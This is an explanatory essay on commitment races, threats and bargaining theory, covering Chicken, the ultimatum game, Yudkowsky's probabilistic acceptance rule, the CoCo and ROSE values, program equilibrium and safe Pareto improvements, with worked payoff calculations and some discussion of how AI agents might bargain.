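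Alice's game of Chicken shows how this works. At first she has thought only of normal drivers, who predict her policy and make their best reply to it, so she plans to dare whatever happens. Then she sees the other driver dare. No normal driver would do this, and it occurs to her that he may be "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever her policy is. (He may not be mad. He might have committed himself because of some idea of fairness that she has never come across.) If c is the probability that she should have given to crazy drivers at the outset, her policies were worth:

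- Dare whatever happens: 5(1 − c) − 100c = 5 − 105c.
- Swerve if he dares: −1, because a normal driver would foresee this and dare too.

With these payoffs, swerving is better if c is above about 5.7%. (The threshold in *Open-minded updatelessness* is 10%, because it uses different payoffs with a milder crash.) If Alice decides that she should have put c at 10%, she concludes that daring had an expected payoff of −5.5 and swerves, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have driven straight into him.

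However, a normal driver can exploit her. If he foresees that seeing him dare will make her think of crazy drivers, he can dare on purpose, and she will swerve. She could prevent this by remaining closed-minded, but then she would crash into every crazy driver she met. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always have both the policy that is best on average and protection from this sort of exploitation, and it favours the policy that is best on average.

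Kokotajlo thought that this didn't end the race, because agents could now compete to do strange things to make others take strange agents seriously. Another contributor answered that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy drivers from the start, since she would have chosen to swerve then too. This is true, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's objection. Open-mindedness saves an agent from a policy that it would have rejected if it had thought of more possibilities. DiGiovanni accepts that it could prevent a war between agents who had merely overlooked each other's idea of fairness, but it can't help two drivers who have already considered every possibility and are each 97% sure that the other will swerve.

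Open-minded agents may also have a reason to become closed-minded. Others may find a fixed policy easier to predict than one that changes whenever the agent has a new idea, and a demand is more effective if others can predict that the agent will stick to it.

### Commitments that nobody sees

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that a commitment is useless unless the other side finds out about it. A driver in Chicken can therefore wear a blindfold so that the other driver can't pressure them by throwing out the steering wheel. If both wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel.

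The formula for daring, 105p − 100, shows why. If a driver commits to daring and the other driver sees her do it, he becomes more likely to swerve, which raises p. If he doesn't see it, p doesn't change, and she does no better than if she had decided to dare at the last moment. She may do worse, because if she finds out that he has committed too, she can no longer swerve and settle for −1.

Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the driver binds himself to act on his current beliefs, hoping the other driver will notice. Blindfolds don't prevent crashes either, since two blindfolded drivers will both dare if each is 97% sure the other will swerve. The commenter's argument removes the reason to commit secretly, but not the reason to make a risky demand.

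DiGiovanni applies the same point to generous commitments. An agent that commits to demanding only a fair share can't influence opponents who set their demands before seeing its commitment. If it expects most of them to yield, it may do better on average by demanding more.

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposes that agents avoid the race by not looking at each other's commitments. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) It reasons that an agent gives up its advantage only when it looks, so until then it can think about its own commitment for as long as it likes. Both sides know that they will be committing without seeing the other's demand, so each has reason to choose a moderate demand and to limit the damage if the two demands overlap.

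The post illustrates this with a pie. Each side commits to a share and promises to destroy whatever the other takes beyond the remainder. It also promises to destroy a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each leaves 49% for the other, and the further punishments bring both down to 47%. In general, if both demand d%, each ends up with x%, where

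x = (100 − d) − ½(d − x), so x = 200 − 3d.

If both sides demand 55%, each gets 35%, and if both demand 60%, each gets only 20%. Each side therefore loses little from a small misjudgement but a lot from a larger one.

The rule needs the further punishment to deter greedy demands, even though it may look spiteful. Suppose one side demands 70% and the other demands 51%. If the side demanding 51% destroyed only the excess, the greedy side would still get 49%, as much as if it had also demanded 51%. It would also have had a chance of getting 70% from somebody who wanted only 30%.

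Updates to the post soon reported doubts, and then a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception for any opponent who became immovable before learning of the exception. The agent would avoid a clash without encouraging anyone to become immovable, because the exception would apply only to those who hadn't known about it. But if many agents reason this way, becoming immovable benefits anyone who does it without knowing about the exception. The post now says that commitment races "may remain a serious problem" and claims only that its rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

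A commenter thought that agents could still deter immovable opponents by refusing to yield to them. Someone who makes himself unable to yield chooses to do so beforehand, and refusing to yield to him punishes that choice. This deters him only if he considers the likely refusal when he chooses.

### Would sensible agents race?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who appears to have committed. He would refuse an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, and making the demand earlier wouldn't help the opponent. His doubts about mutual defection led him to TDT, and he recommends similar doubt about any argument that whoever commits first must get $9 out of $10, especially if the argument favours the agent that has done less thinking.

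DiGiovanni doesn't think we can learn much about dividing $10 from success with the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agents may have different ideas of a fair split and may choose their policies before they know anything about each other. Soto adds that Yudkowsky's approach relies on the opponent adapting to him. An opponent could equally try to make Yudkowsky adapt, by punishing him for any idea of fairness that differs from the opponent's own.

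Kokotajlo agrees that agents who behaved as Yudkowsky recommends would probably be safe. By Kokotajlo's definition, these agents aren't consequentialists, because they refuse some demands even when accepting would leave them better off. But under the standard accounts of rationality, an agent should make its best reply to what others do. Kokotajlo worries that people will build AIs that follow this rule, and that these AIs may get caught in a race to commit before they are wise enough to change.

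Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai thought it was also plausible that the best anyone can do is race as cleverly as possible, or combine racing with trading in some messy way. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need. Yudkowsky's claim that sensible agents wouldn't race is therefore a prediction about a theory that nobody has worked out yet.

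Kokotajlo is more optimistic than his essay might suggest. An agent has a strong incentive to bully others only if it is confident that they will give in. He expects evolution, culture or training to have given most real agents, human or artificial, some defences against exploitation, such as flying into a rage when cheated or insisting on a fair share. He also thinks societies can protect people who would give in. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, but kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

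The thresholds support him more in some cases than in others. In Chicken, daring stops being worthwhile if a driver thinks that even 5% of opponents will refuse to swerve, so a few agents with defences would protect everyone else. In the example of the two AIs and the contested resource, locking in a demand remains worthwhile even if up to 40% of opponents refuse to give way. An agent that hardly minded fighting would lock in a demand even if a larger share refused.

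DiGiovanni mainly objects that a bully can adopt the same defences. An agent who fears that compromising will weaken its bargaining position can commit to never compromising, and it can then resist pressure to be fair just as well as a fair agent can resist pressure to give in. An agent who never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, as Kokotajlo says, but it can still be hurt. The opponent may gain nothing by hurting it and may simply be carrying out a commitment he reasonably expected to benefit from when he made it.

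DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo don't disagree by much. DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so fair demands are safer. Kokotajlo accepts that both bullies and their potential victims have a reason to commit early, but still regards the problem as one of his top priorities. Both would also like AI systems to put off the most dangerous decisions. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI should avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. DiGiovanni would leave the choice of a bargaining policy to more capable future AIs, but would first put safeguards in place, such as safe Pareto improvements, to limit the damage if their demands are incompatible.

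## Can a target make threats unprofitable without always refusing them?

A driver in Chicken who always yields to committed opponents will meet more of them, while one who never yields will crash into every committed opponent she meets. A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) concluded from this that neither policy could be right. Yudkowsky's answer is to yield sometimes, but rarely enough that the opponent would have done better with a fair deal.

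### The rule in the ultimatum game

In the Ultimatum Game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Suppose they have $10 to divide and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she would accept anything, a proposer who can predict her response will offer $1. If she rejects everything below $5, he does best to offer $5, but two people whose ideas of fairness differ by a cent may both get nothing.

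Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if she accepts, so he averages slightly less than $5. If he offers $3, she accepts with a probability below 5/7 by a slightly larger margin, so his average is slightly lower still. In Yudkowsky's online novel, children learn this by dividing twelve sweets, and they understand that a rejection isn't a punishment.

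The rule also works in games where a refusal leaves the other side with something other than zero. Let F be what the threatener would get from the fair deal, K what he gets if the target gives in, and D what he gets if she refuses. If she gives in with probability p, he expects pK + (1 − p)D. This is less than F as long as

p < (F − D) ÷ (K − D).

In the ultimatum game, D is 0 and F is 5, so p must be below 5/K. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a 2016 article on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, suggests raising 5/K to the power 1.01, so that the proposer's expected gain falls slightly as he keeps more. The responder would then accept an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer would get $4.98 on average and she would get $3.32.

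A reader of Samin's essay on giving in to threats thought of a simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. If the responder's share is x, the proposer's expected payoff is 10x(1 − x), which is also highest at an even split. The table compares the two rules, using the limit of 5/K for Yudkowsky's.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule: accept just under | Proposer, responder expect about | Proportional rule: accept | Proposer, responder expect |
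|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always accept) | $5.00, $5.00 | 50% | $2.50, $2.50 |
| $4 | 83% | $5.00, $3.33 | 40% | $2.40, $1.60 |
| $3 | 71% | $5.00, $2.14 | 30% | $2.10, $0.90 |
| $1 | 56% | $5.00, $0.56 | 10% | $0.90, $0.10 |

Both rules make a fair offer the proposer's best choice, but a responder following the proportional rule rejects half of all fair offers. A responder following Yudkowsky's rule accepts as often as possible without rewarding unfair offers.

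Rejecting everything below $5 is a stronger deterrent than either, because a proposer who offers $4 then gets nothing instead of almost $5 on average. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using the rule in ordinary life, added that an optimistic proposer might make a low offer and hope for a lucky roll. The responder gains from randomising only when a proposer makes an unfair offer anyway, perhaps by honest mistake.

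The essay's author ran a risk analysis team at a financial technology company. Before a performance review, the author told the boss that the chance of staying in the job would be 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after a formal warning. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the author stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, so the arrangement relied on trust, since someone who has just received a poor but acceptable offer has a strong incentive to ignore the die.

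### What people do

Arbital reports an experiment in which responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. A proposer could therefore expect to keep $4.80 on average by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3, so an even split was his best offer, though only just. People who scored highly on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 about 92% of the time. With them, he would have done better to offer $4, since he could expect to keep $5.52 on average, compared with $4.95 if he offered $5.

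The average responder was much harsher towards an offer of $3 than Yudkowsky's rule requires. Arbital suggests that this may make sense if some responders are "doves", who accept low offers readily. Suppose doves accept $3 with probability 90% and everyone else accepts it with probability 70%. The proposer then makes $6.30 on average from a dove and $4.90 from anyone else. If he can't tell them apart, offering $3 earns him more than an even split when more than one responder in fourteen is a dove. If a fifth were doves, the others would have to accept less than about 67% of the time to make the offer unprofitable. A target who wants to deter threats may therefore have to refuse more often to make up for other people's leniency.

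### Why five?

The formula protects any idea of fairness equally, including a greedy one. A responder who thinks that $9 is her fair share, leaving $1 for the proposer, would accept an even split with probability just below 1/5. A proposer who takes her policy as given would offer her $9.

Arbital reaches this conclusion without probabilities. If a CDT proposer can predict an updateless responder, he offers her $9 because she would reject anything less. If the proposer is updateless and the responder follows CDT, he offers $1 and she takes it. An agent that ranks policies by its own payoff therefore asks for nearly everything when the other side is sure to adapt, and it needs some further reason to ask for half.

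Yudkowsky's proposal is for two updateless agents, neither of whom will simply adapt to the other. In Arbital's example, they might consider $5 each fair because it is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain according to what each party contributes. If everyone expects the others to use this standard, nobody gains by claiming more than the others think is fair or by settling for less. The proposer protects himself the same way the responder does. If she will take nothing below $9, he can offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that she expects no more than $4.95.

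The responder is also making a threat by Parfit's definition, because rejecting $4 costs her $4 and the proposer $6. Her policy differs from a blackmailer's in what she demands, so someone who objects to blackmail but not to her policy must already have a view of what each side deserves.

### Chicken, and who pays for deterrence

Samin applies the rule to Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier and a fair coin worth 2 to each driver. A driver who has committed to daring gets 5 if the target swerves and −100 if she doesn't. She can therefore swerve with any probability below 102/105, or about 97.1%, without making his commitment profitable. Samin rounds this down to 97%.

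| How the drivers play | Committed driver expects | Target expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment: both follow the coin | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Target always swerves | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Target swerves 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 | −2.12 |
| Target never swerves | −100 | −100 | −200 |

Compared with the coin, the commitment lowers the payoff of the driver who made it by 0.15 points and the target's by 5.97, so the target bears nearly all of the pair's 6.12-point loss. Similarly, when the proposer in the ultimatum game offers $4, the pair lose about $1.67 on average compared with an even split, and the responder bears the whole loss.

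This result follows from the rule's design, which takes away the threatener's profit but doesn't share out the damage. Once the target faces a committed driver, she would do better to swerve for certain and get −1. The rule benefits her only by deterring drivers from committing.

Suppose a share s of drivers will commit no matter what she does, and the rest will commit only if they gain from it. If she always swerves, they all commit and she gets −1. If she follows the rule, she averages 2(1 − s) − 3.97s, which is better than −1 as long as s is below about half. If she never swerves, she averages 2(1 − s) − 100s, which is better than −1 only when s is below about 3%. So when some opponents can't be deterred, the rule does much better than refusing every threat.

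Its weakness is the small margin. If a driver thinks she swerves 98% of the time instead of 97%, he expects 2.9 points from committing and will do it. A driver who takes slight pleasure in her losses might also commit. She can guard against such drivers by swerving only 90% of the time, which lowers a committed driver's expected payoff to −5.5, but she then loses an average of 10.9 points each time she meets one.

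### When the two sides disagree about fairness

The idea behind the rule predates the use of dice. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, describes a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents who can read each other's code get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One agent insists on defecting in a single round while the other cooperates throughout, which would give the defector 14 and its partner 9. Yudkowsky thinks the partner should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because an agent that accepted such terms would never get better ones.

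But suppose the other agent sincerely believes that the fair result is 11 for its partner and 13 for itself. Yudkowsky proposes that the two settle on something like 10 for the partner and 11 for the other agent. Both get less than the 12 they would have got if they had agreed that 12 each was fair, so the other agent gains nothing by skewing its idea of fairness. They lose 3 points between them, compared with 8 if they had defected throughout.

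To find such a settlement, each agent lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome must be worse for both agents than the one before it. The agents then look for a point where their lists meet. Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each agent should instead get whatever the *other* agent considers its fair share, here 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11.

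The small penalty in Yudkowsky's version fixes a flaw in Armstrong's. In Armstrong's version, an agent's idea of fairness doesn't affect its own payoff, so it can declare that its partner deserves very little without losing anything. A commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose whatever hurts others most when their own payoff is the same either way. Yudkowsky worried more about a population in which a few agents accept exploitative terms. If agents lose nothing by being greedy with everyone else, each has a reason to become greedy to exploit those few, and greedy agents then destroy a great deal of value when they meet.

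DiGiovanni accepts that two agents who have agreed to use descending lists avoid both conflict and bad incentives. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he asks whether they would agree to use them. His example is an AI called Clippy, which doesn't mind conflict very much and is confident that another AI, Friendly, will back down. Clippy declines to use the lists because it expects that if it agreed, Friendly would have less to fear from a disagreement and would demand more. Friendly could promise not to increase its demands, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the lists.

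### Unknown payoffs

To use the formula, the target has to know how much a refusal would hurt the threatener. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about this to refuse outright. A target who knows a little should give in rarely enough to be certain that the threat is unprofitable.

Being careful in this way can leave the target much worse off. Suppose the committed driver might lose either 100 points or only 10 in a crash. If the target assumes 100 and swerves 97% of the time, but he would lose only 10, he expects 4.55 points and benefits from committing. To deter him in both cases, she must swerve less than 80% of the time. If he would actually lose 100, she then expects about −21 from a meeting, instead of the −3.97 she would have expected had she known.

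A threatener can exploit this by exaggerating how much a crash would hurt him, so that the target thinks a small risk of one will deter him. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky devised his rule after Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can both guarantee a Pareto-optimal result and give agents no reason to lie about their utilities. Yudkowsky's rule gives up a little of the joint gain to discourage lies about what is fair, but the calculation for Chicken shows that agents can still benefit from lying about their payoffs.

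### Opponents that act like stones

Samin recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if the target cannot influence it. He later explained that by "stone" he meant a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs, not a natural boulder. His agents do swerve to avoid natural boulders.

Arbital makes the same distinction in the ultimatum game. If a proposer faces a robot programmed to reject every offer below $9 and believes that someone designed it, he should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. If he always gave in, any agent facing him could profit by rewriting itself as such a robot. But a farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody designed the field to exploit him.

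People seem to make a similar distinction. Arbital cites experiments in which the rules prevented the proposer from offering more than $2. Responders were far more likely to accept $2 under those rules than when the proposer chose to offer that amount.

A critic of these theories saw a deeper problem in an agent taking $1 from a natural rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock ends up with $9, more than a follower of the agent's own theory would get in the rock's place. A defender answered that this isn't a fair problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the payoff depends on how the player came to be and not just on what it does. The defender added that nobody can exploit this, since a rock that someone builds for the purpose gets slightly less than $5. The critic replied that a theory can hardly claim to be the best at fair problems if playing against its own followers doesn't count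 as one.

The defender is right that building a rock is unprofitable against a target who can recognise it. A target who can't tell built rocks from natural ones has to respond to both in the same way. In the ultimatum game, a target who accepts the rock's $1 five times in nine loses only 44 cents on average when the rock is natural. But in Chicken, a driver who suspected every boulder of being a trick would drive into 3% of the real ones.

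### A better offer after a refusal

The rule assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation. Suppose the proposer can make another offer after a refusal, and the responder judges each offer separately. The proposer first asks to keep $9, then lowers his demand by a dollar after each refusal until he offers an even split. The responder accepts each offer with the probability that would make it unprofitable if it were the only one. Working backwards from the even split gives him an expected payoff of about $8.33 and her $1.67.

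A commenter who had raised this problem on Samin's essay suggested that after rejecting one unfair offer, the responder could refuse to consider any more unfair ones. Samin replied that this doesn't help, because the proposer can make a fair offer next. Suppose he first asks to keep $9 of the $10, which she accepts with probability 5/9. If she rejects it, he offers her $5. He can then expect 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or about $7.22, and she can expect the remaining $2.78.

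This goes wrong because the proposer can fall back on an even split after a refusal, which makes D in the general formula 5 instead of 0. Since F is also 5, the highest safe probability of accepting is zero, so she should always reject the first offer. If the delay reduced the money to $8, his half would be worth only $4, and she could accept the $9 demand up to 20% of the time. In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky warns of a related problem with outside opportunities. A buyer who offers an unfairly low price loses nothing when a seller supplies only half the paperclips he wants, as long as he can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

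Samin therefore advised rejecting opening offers from anyone likely to improve on them, and explaining that a refusal by dice will be final. The responder can bargain as usual until the proposer reaches his best offer, and only then roll the dice. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because people sometimes have honest reasons to reopen negotiations. A seller might try another buyer and find that alternative worse than she expected, or one side might learn something about the value of the goods. A target who never reopens negotiations misses such deals, but she often can't tell an honest reason from a bargaining tactic that she would reward by reopening them.

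### Punishing the target's idea of fairness

Even when the payoffs are known and there is only one offer, the rule deters a threatener only if he chooses his demand in response to the target's policy. As Soto objects, he may instead punish the target for having an idea of fairness different from his, to give her a reason to change it.

For example, a proposer who considers $8 his fair share might offer $2 to anyone certain to accept it and $1 to everyone else. A responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule gets the $1 offer and expects about 55 cents, so she would do better to adopt the proposer's standard and take $2. Punishing her costs him only about 3 cents under Arbital's version of the rule, since he expects $4.97 from a responder who follows it and would get $5 from an even split. He gets $8 from each responder who abandons the rule, so his policy pays if as few as one in a hundred do.

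Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents won't play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets $9. They will act so that neither side gains by trying to be more sophisticated than the other. If an opponent is foolish enough to try, Yudkowsky would refuse anything below $9, however sophisticated the opponent is.

Refusing so firmly weakens the proposer's incentive. If responders who stick to their principles reject his $1 offer, he gets nothing from them, and his policy is profitable only if more than 62.5% of responders give in. But the responder also loses the small amount she would have received, which Soto pointed out is bad luck for her too. Soto also argued that Yudkowsky's principle that nobody should profit from greater sophistication is an idea of fairness that other agents may not share. A new AI that expects most others to simulate it and adapt has a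 reason to be stubborn.

DiGiovanni thinks a policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones more often the more unfair they are would end conflict only if nearly every capable agent followed it or the other side reliably made its best reply. He doubts that either condition holds, since an opponent has the same reason as the target not to adapt. Yudkowsky explains in his reply how a target can keep an opponent from profiting, but not how the target can avoid the loss if the opponent has already committed.

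### Does the rule follow from a theory?

If we assume a fair split and an opponent who makes his best reply, a line of algebra shows that the rule deters him. Deriving the split and the opponent's behaviour from a decision theory is much harder. Arbital says that nobody had derived a solution for two updateless agents "from scratch in any plausible system", and a copy of the article still said so in July 2026.

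*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, made part of the idea precise. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The post proves that if these sets satisfy a continuity condition, they share at least one outcome, and the players can choose a shared outcome such that no other is better for everyone. In one example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0. Each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. It lowers that 0.8 limit on the other's payoff by 0.1 for every point its own payoff falls below 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each. The proof shows that players with given ideas of fairness can reach some agreement, but it doesn't explain why they should hold those ideas.

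More recently, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) used the proof checker Lean to verify related results about programs that can read each other's code. One such program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two copies cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. The paper's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result doesn't show how two bargainers should divide a gain. Nobody appears to have derived Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, or the fair split it starts from, from TDT, UDT or FDT.

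## Can agents agree in advance on rules that limit what threats gain or destroy?

A target can adopt Yudkowsky's acceptance rule without anyone else's consent, but she suffers most of the loss when an opponent ignores it. Agents who expect to deal with each other could instead agree on rules before anyone makes a demand. They might choose a formula for dividing their gains, let each other read the programs that will act for them, or arrange for failed threats to do less damage.

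### Dividing gains when threats count

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, measured from a starting point that is usually what each would get if they failed to agree. In 1953 the mathematician John Nash extended his solution to parties who can influence the starting point. Each announces a threat that it must carry out if talks fail. The two threats together determine the starting point, and the parties then divide whatever they can gain beyond it.

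If the parties can pay each other, they do best to maximise their joint payoff and split the gain equally. Each should therefore choose the threat that would put it furthest ahead of the other, even if carrying it out would be costly. The result is the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed. A player's CoCo value is

½ × greatest joint payoff + ½ × the player's lead,

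where the lead is the value of a game in which this player tries to get as far ahead as possible and the other tries to prevent it.

Suppose two players get $5 each, and one then acquires a button that destroys $6 of the other's payoff at no cost to himself. The greatest joint payoff is still $10. If he pressed the button, he would have $5 and she would have −$1, a lead of $6. His CoCo value is therefore 5 + 3 = $8 and hers is 5 − 3 = $2, although he never presses the button. Starting from the threat gives the same answer. Not pressing the button saves $6, which they split equally, so he goes from $5 to $8 and she goes from −$1 to $2.

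In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the LessWrong contributor Diffractor points out that someone who could do $1,000 of harm at no cost to himself could demand $500 under this rule, so everyone who expects to bargain by it has a reason to invent worse ways of hurting the others.

The CoCo value doesn't reward threats that hurt both sides equally. If the baron publishes the countess's letters, each of them loses 100, so his lead doesn't change and he gets nothing for keeping quiet. If he lost only 20, publishing would give him a lead of 80, and she would pay him 40.

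The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a list of attractive conditions, so a rule that resists threats has to violate at least one of them. Diffractor would give up the condition that having more options never makes a player worse off. For example, in Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can expect others to swerve. If someone adds a steering wheel, the others can start demanding that she swerve some of the time.

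Diffractor's first suggestion was to count only threats that each side would still want to carry out if talks failed. If pressing the button cost its owner a cent, he would have no reason to press it after talks failed, so each player would keep $5. But some games have several starting points that pass this test. In Chicken, either driver could be the one who swerves while the other dares, so the drivers would have to bargain over which starting point to use.

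A commenter also thought that UDT and FDT agents have no reason to accept this restriction. They choose policies, and a policy of carrying out the harsher threat gets them a better deal. The restriction would also encourage players to change their preferences before bargaining, so that they would really want to carry out the harsher threat.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

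1. A coin toss gives one player the initiative.
2. He chooses an action, assuming that she will respond with whatever is best for her.
3. He offers to pay her just enough to choose the response that maximises their joint payoff instead. He keeps the rest, which is his extractable surplus.
4. She guarantees him that amount if he will help her reach the greatest joint payoff in the whole game, and she keeps what remains.
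5. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what they would get with and without the initiative.

This comes to

½ × greatest joint payoff + ½ × (own extractable surplus − other's extractable surplus).

In the button example, suppose he has the initiative. If he leaves the button alone, their joint payoff is $10 and she can get $5, so he can extract $5. If he presses it, their joint payoff is $4 and she gets −$1, so he can still extract only $5. She can extract $5 from him too, so each has a ROSE value of $5. A more destructive button wouldn't help him, because pressing it lowers the joint payoff and her best payoff by the same amount. Diffractor proved that giving players buttons like this never changes their ROSE values.

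The proof covers only harm that doesn't depend on what the target does. Suppose she can keep her $5 or hand it over, and he can install a device that destroys $6 of her payoff only if she keeps the money. With the device in place, she does best by handing over the money, which leaves her with nothing. Their joint payoff is still $10, so he can extract all of it. His ROSE value rises to 5 + ½ × (10 − 5) = $7.50.

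The table compares the two rules, with the threatener's payoff first.

| What the threatener acquires | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| A button that destroys $6 | $8, $2 | $5, $5 |
| A button that destroys $100 | $55, −$45 | $5, $5 |
| A device that destroys $6 if she keeps her money | $8, $2 | $7.50, $2.50 |
| A device that destroys $100 if she keeps her money | $10, $0 | $7.50, $2.50 |

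The device works like the program in mechanical blackmail, so the ROSE value doesn't stop that sort of threat from being profitable. It does ensure that the threatener never gets more than the $10 he would have if she handed over everything, and he gets that much only when he has the initiative. He therefore gains nothing extra by making the device more destructive. If both sides built such devices, Diffractor expects the result to resemble tossing a coin to decide who gets their way completely.

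One reader objected that the ROSE value would ruin an honest baker. Bob has baked a loaf that is worth $3 to Alice, and he can either give it to her or put it in the bin. He gets nothing from binning it, so she can pay him a cent and keep nearly all of the $3 in value. The reader suggested that they could bargain before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice would commit to paying $1.01 for the loaf. If she wants bread only half the time, she would commit to paying $2.02 whenever she does. Bob would cover his costs but make almost no profit.

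Under the CoCo value, Bob would get $1.50 because he could threaten to bin the loaf. Under the ROSE value, he would also get $1.50 if he could install a till that bins the loaf unless Alice pays $3. The till would let him extract $3 when he had the initiative, just as Alice can when she has it. But the till is the same kind of device that a threatener uses, so a rule that lets a shopkeeper profit from a fixed price will also let an extorter profit from a conditional threat, unless the parties can agree on a default that distinguishes the two.

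The agents would also have to agree on which rule to use. The owner of the $6 button gets $8 under the CoCo value and $5 under the ROSE value, so he has a reason to hold out for the CoCo value. Diffractor acknowledges having no argument that the ROSE value follows from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's code can make agreements binding. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program to play a game and no player could do better by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one example is for both players to submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Each player then gets 2. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most 1.

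This program is fragile, because an extra space in one copy's code would make both copies defect. A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs can cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

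Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof of this statement, so the statement is true if it is provable, and one can prove this implication from the code. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. If both programs search for long enough, they find a proof and cooperate, even if their code differs in detail.

In another method, a program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and the others copy it, so both programs cooperate.

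*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* emphasises that CDT agents can use all these methods. Submitting a program causally affects what the other program does, because the other program reads it and responds. A CDT agent still defects if it can only choose between cooperating and defecting, with no program for the other side to read.

Programs can enforce unfair deals just as well as fair ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe folk theorems, which show that players who can make suitable commitments can sustain any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.

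In Chicken, a driver can guarantee herself −1 by swerving. Suppose each driver submits a program that follows an agreed lottery if the other program does too, and otherwise dares. A driver who submits anything else can get no more than −1, so the programs can sustain any of these deals:

- Both follow a fair coin and get 2 on average.
- The first driver dares and the second swerves 59 times in 60, with the roles reversed the other time. The first driver gets 4.9 on average and the second gets −0.9.
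- Both swerve 99.1% of the time and crash 0.9% of the time, and each gets −0.9 on average.

Both drivers would prefer the fair coin to the last deal, but neither can get out of that deal by changing only her own program. Being able to read each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not determine which deal the players reach.

Agents may not reach any deal. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The people will meet only if both assistants choose the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

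An assistant might use a flexible program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists on the other slot. If the other assistant is flexible with probability p and otherwise always insists, then insisting is worth 3p. Being flexible is worth 1 − p, because two flexible programs each ask for their own slot and their owners don't meet. So insisting is better when p is above 25%. If both sides think p is above 25%, both insist, and their owners don't meet even though each program could read the other.

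### Replacing a failed threat

Parties who can't agree on a fair division may still agree to make their conflicts less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) define a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how a game is played that leaves no party worse off, whatever the parties would otherwise have done.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann, which introduced the term "surrogate goal". A target adopts a new, otherwise pointless aim, such as never being shot with a water pistol. If she gives in to a water pistol exactly as often as she would to a gun, a robber may as well use the water pistol, and she only gets wet if she refuses and he fires.

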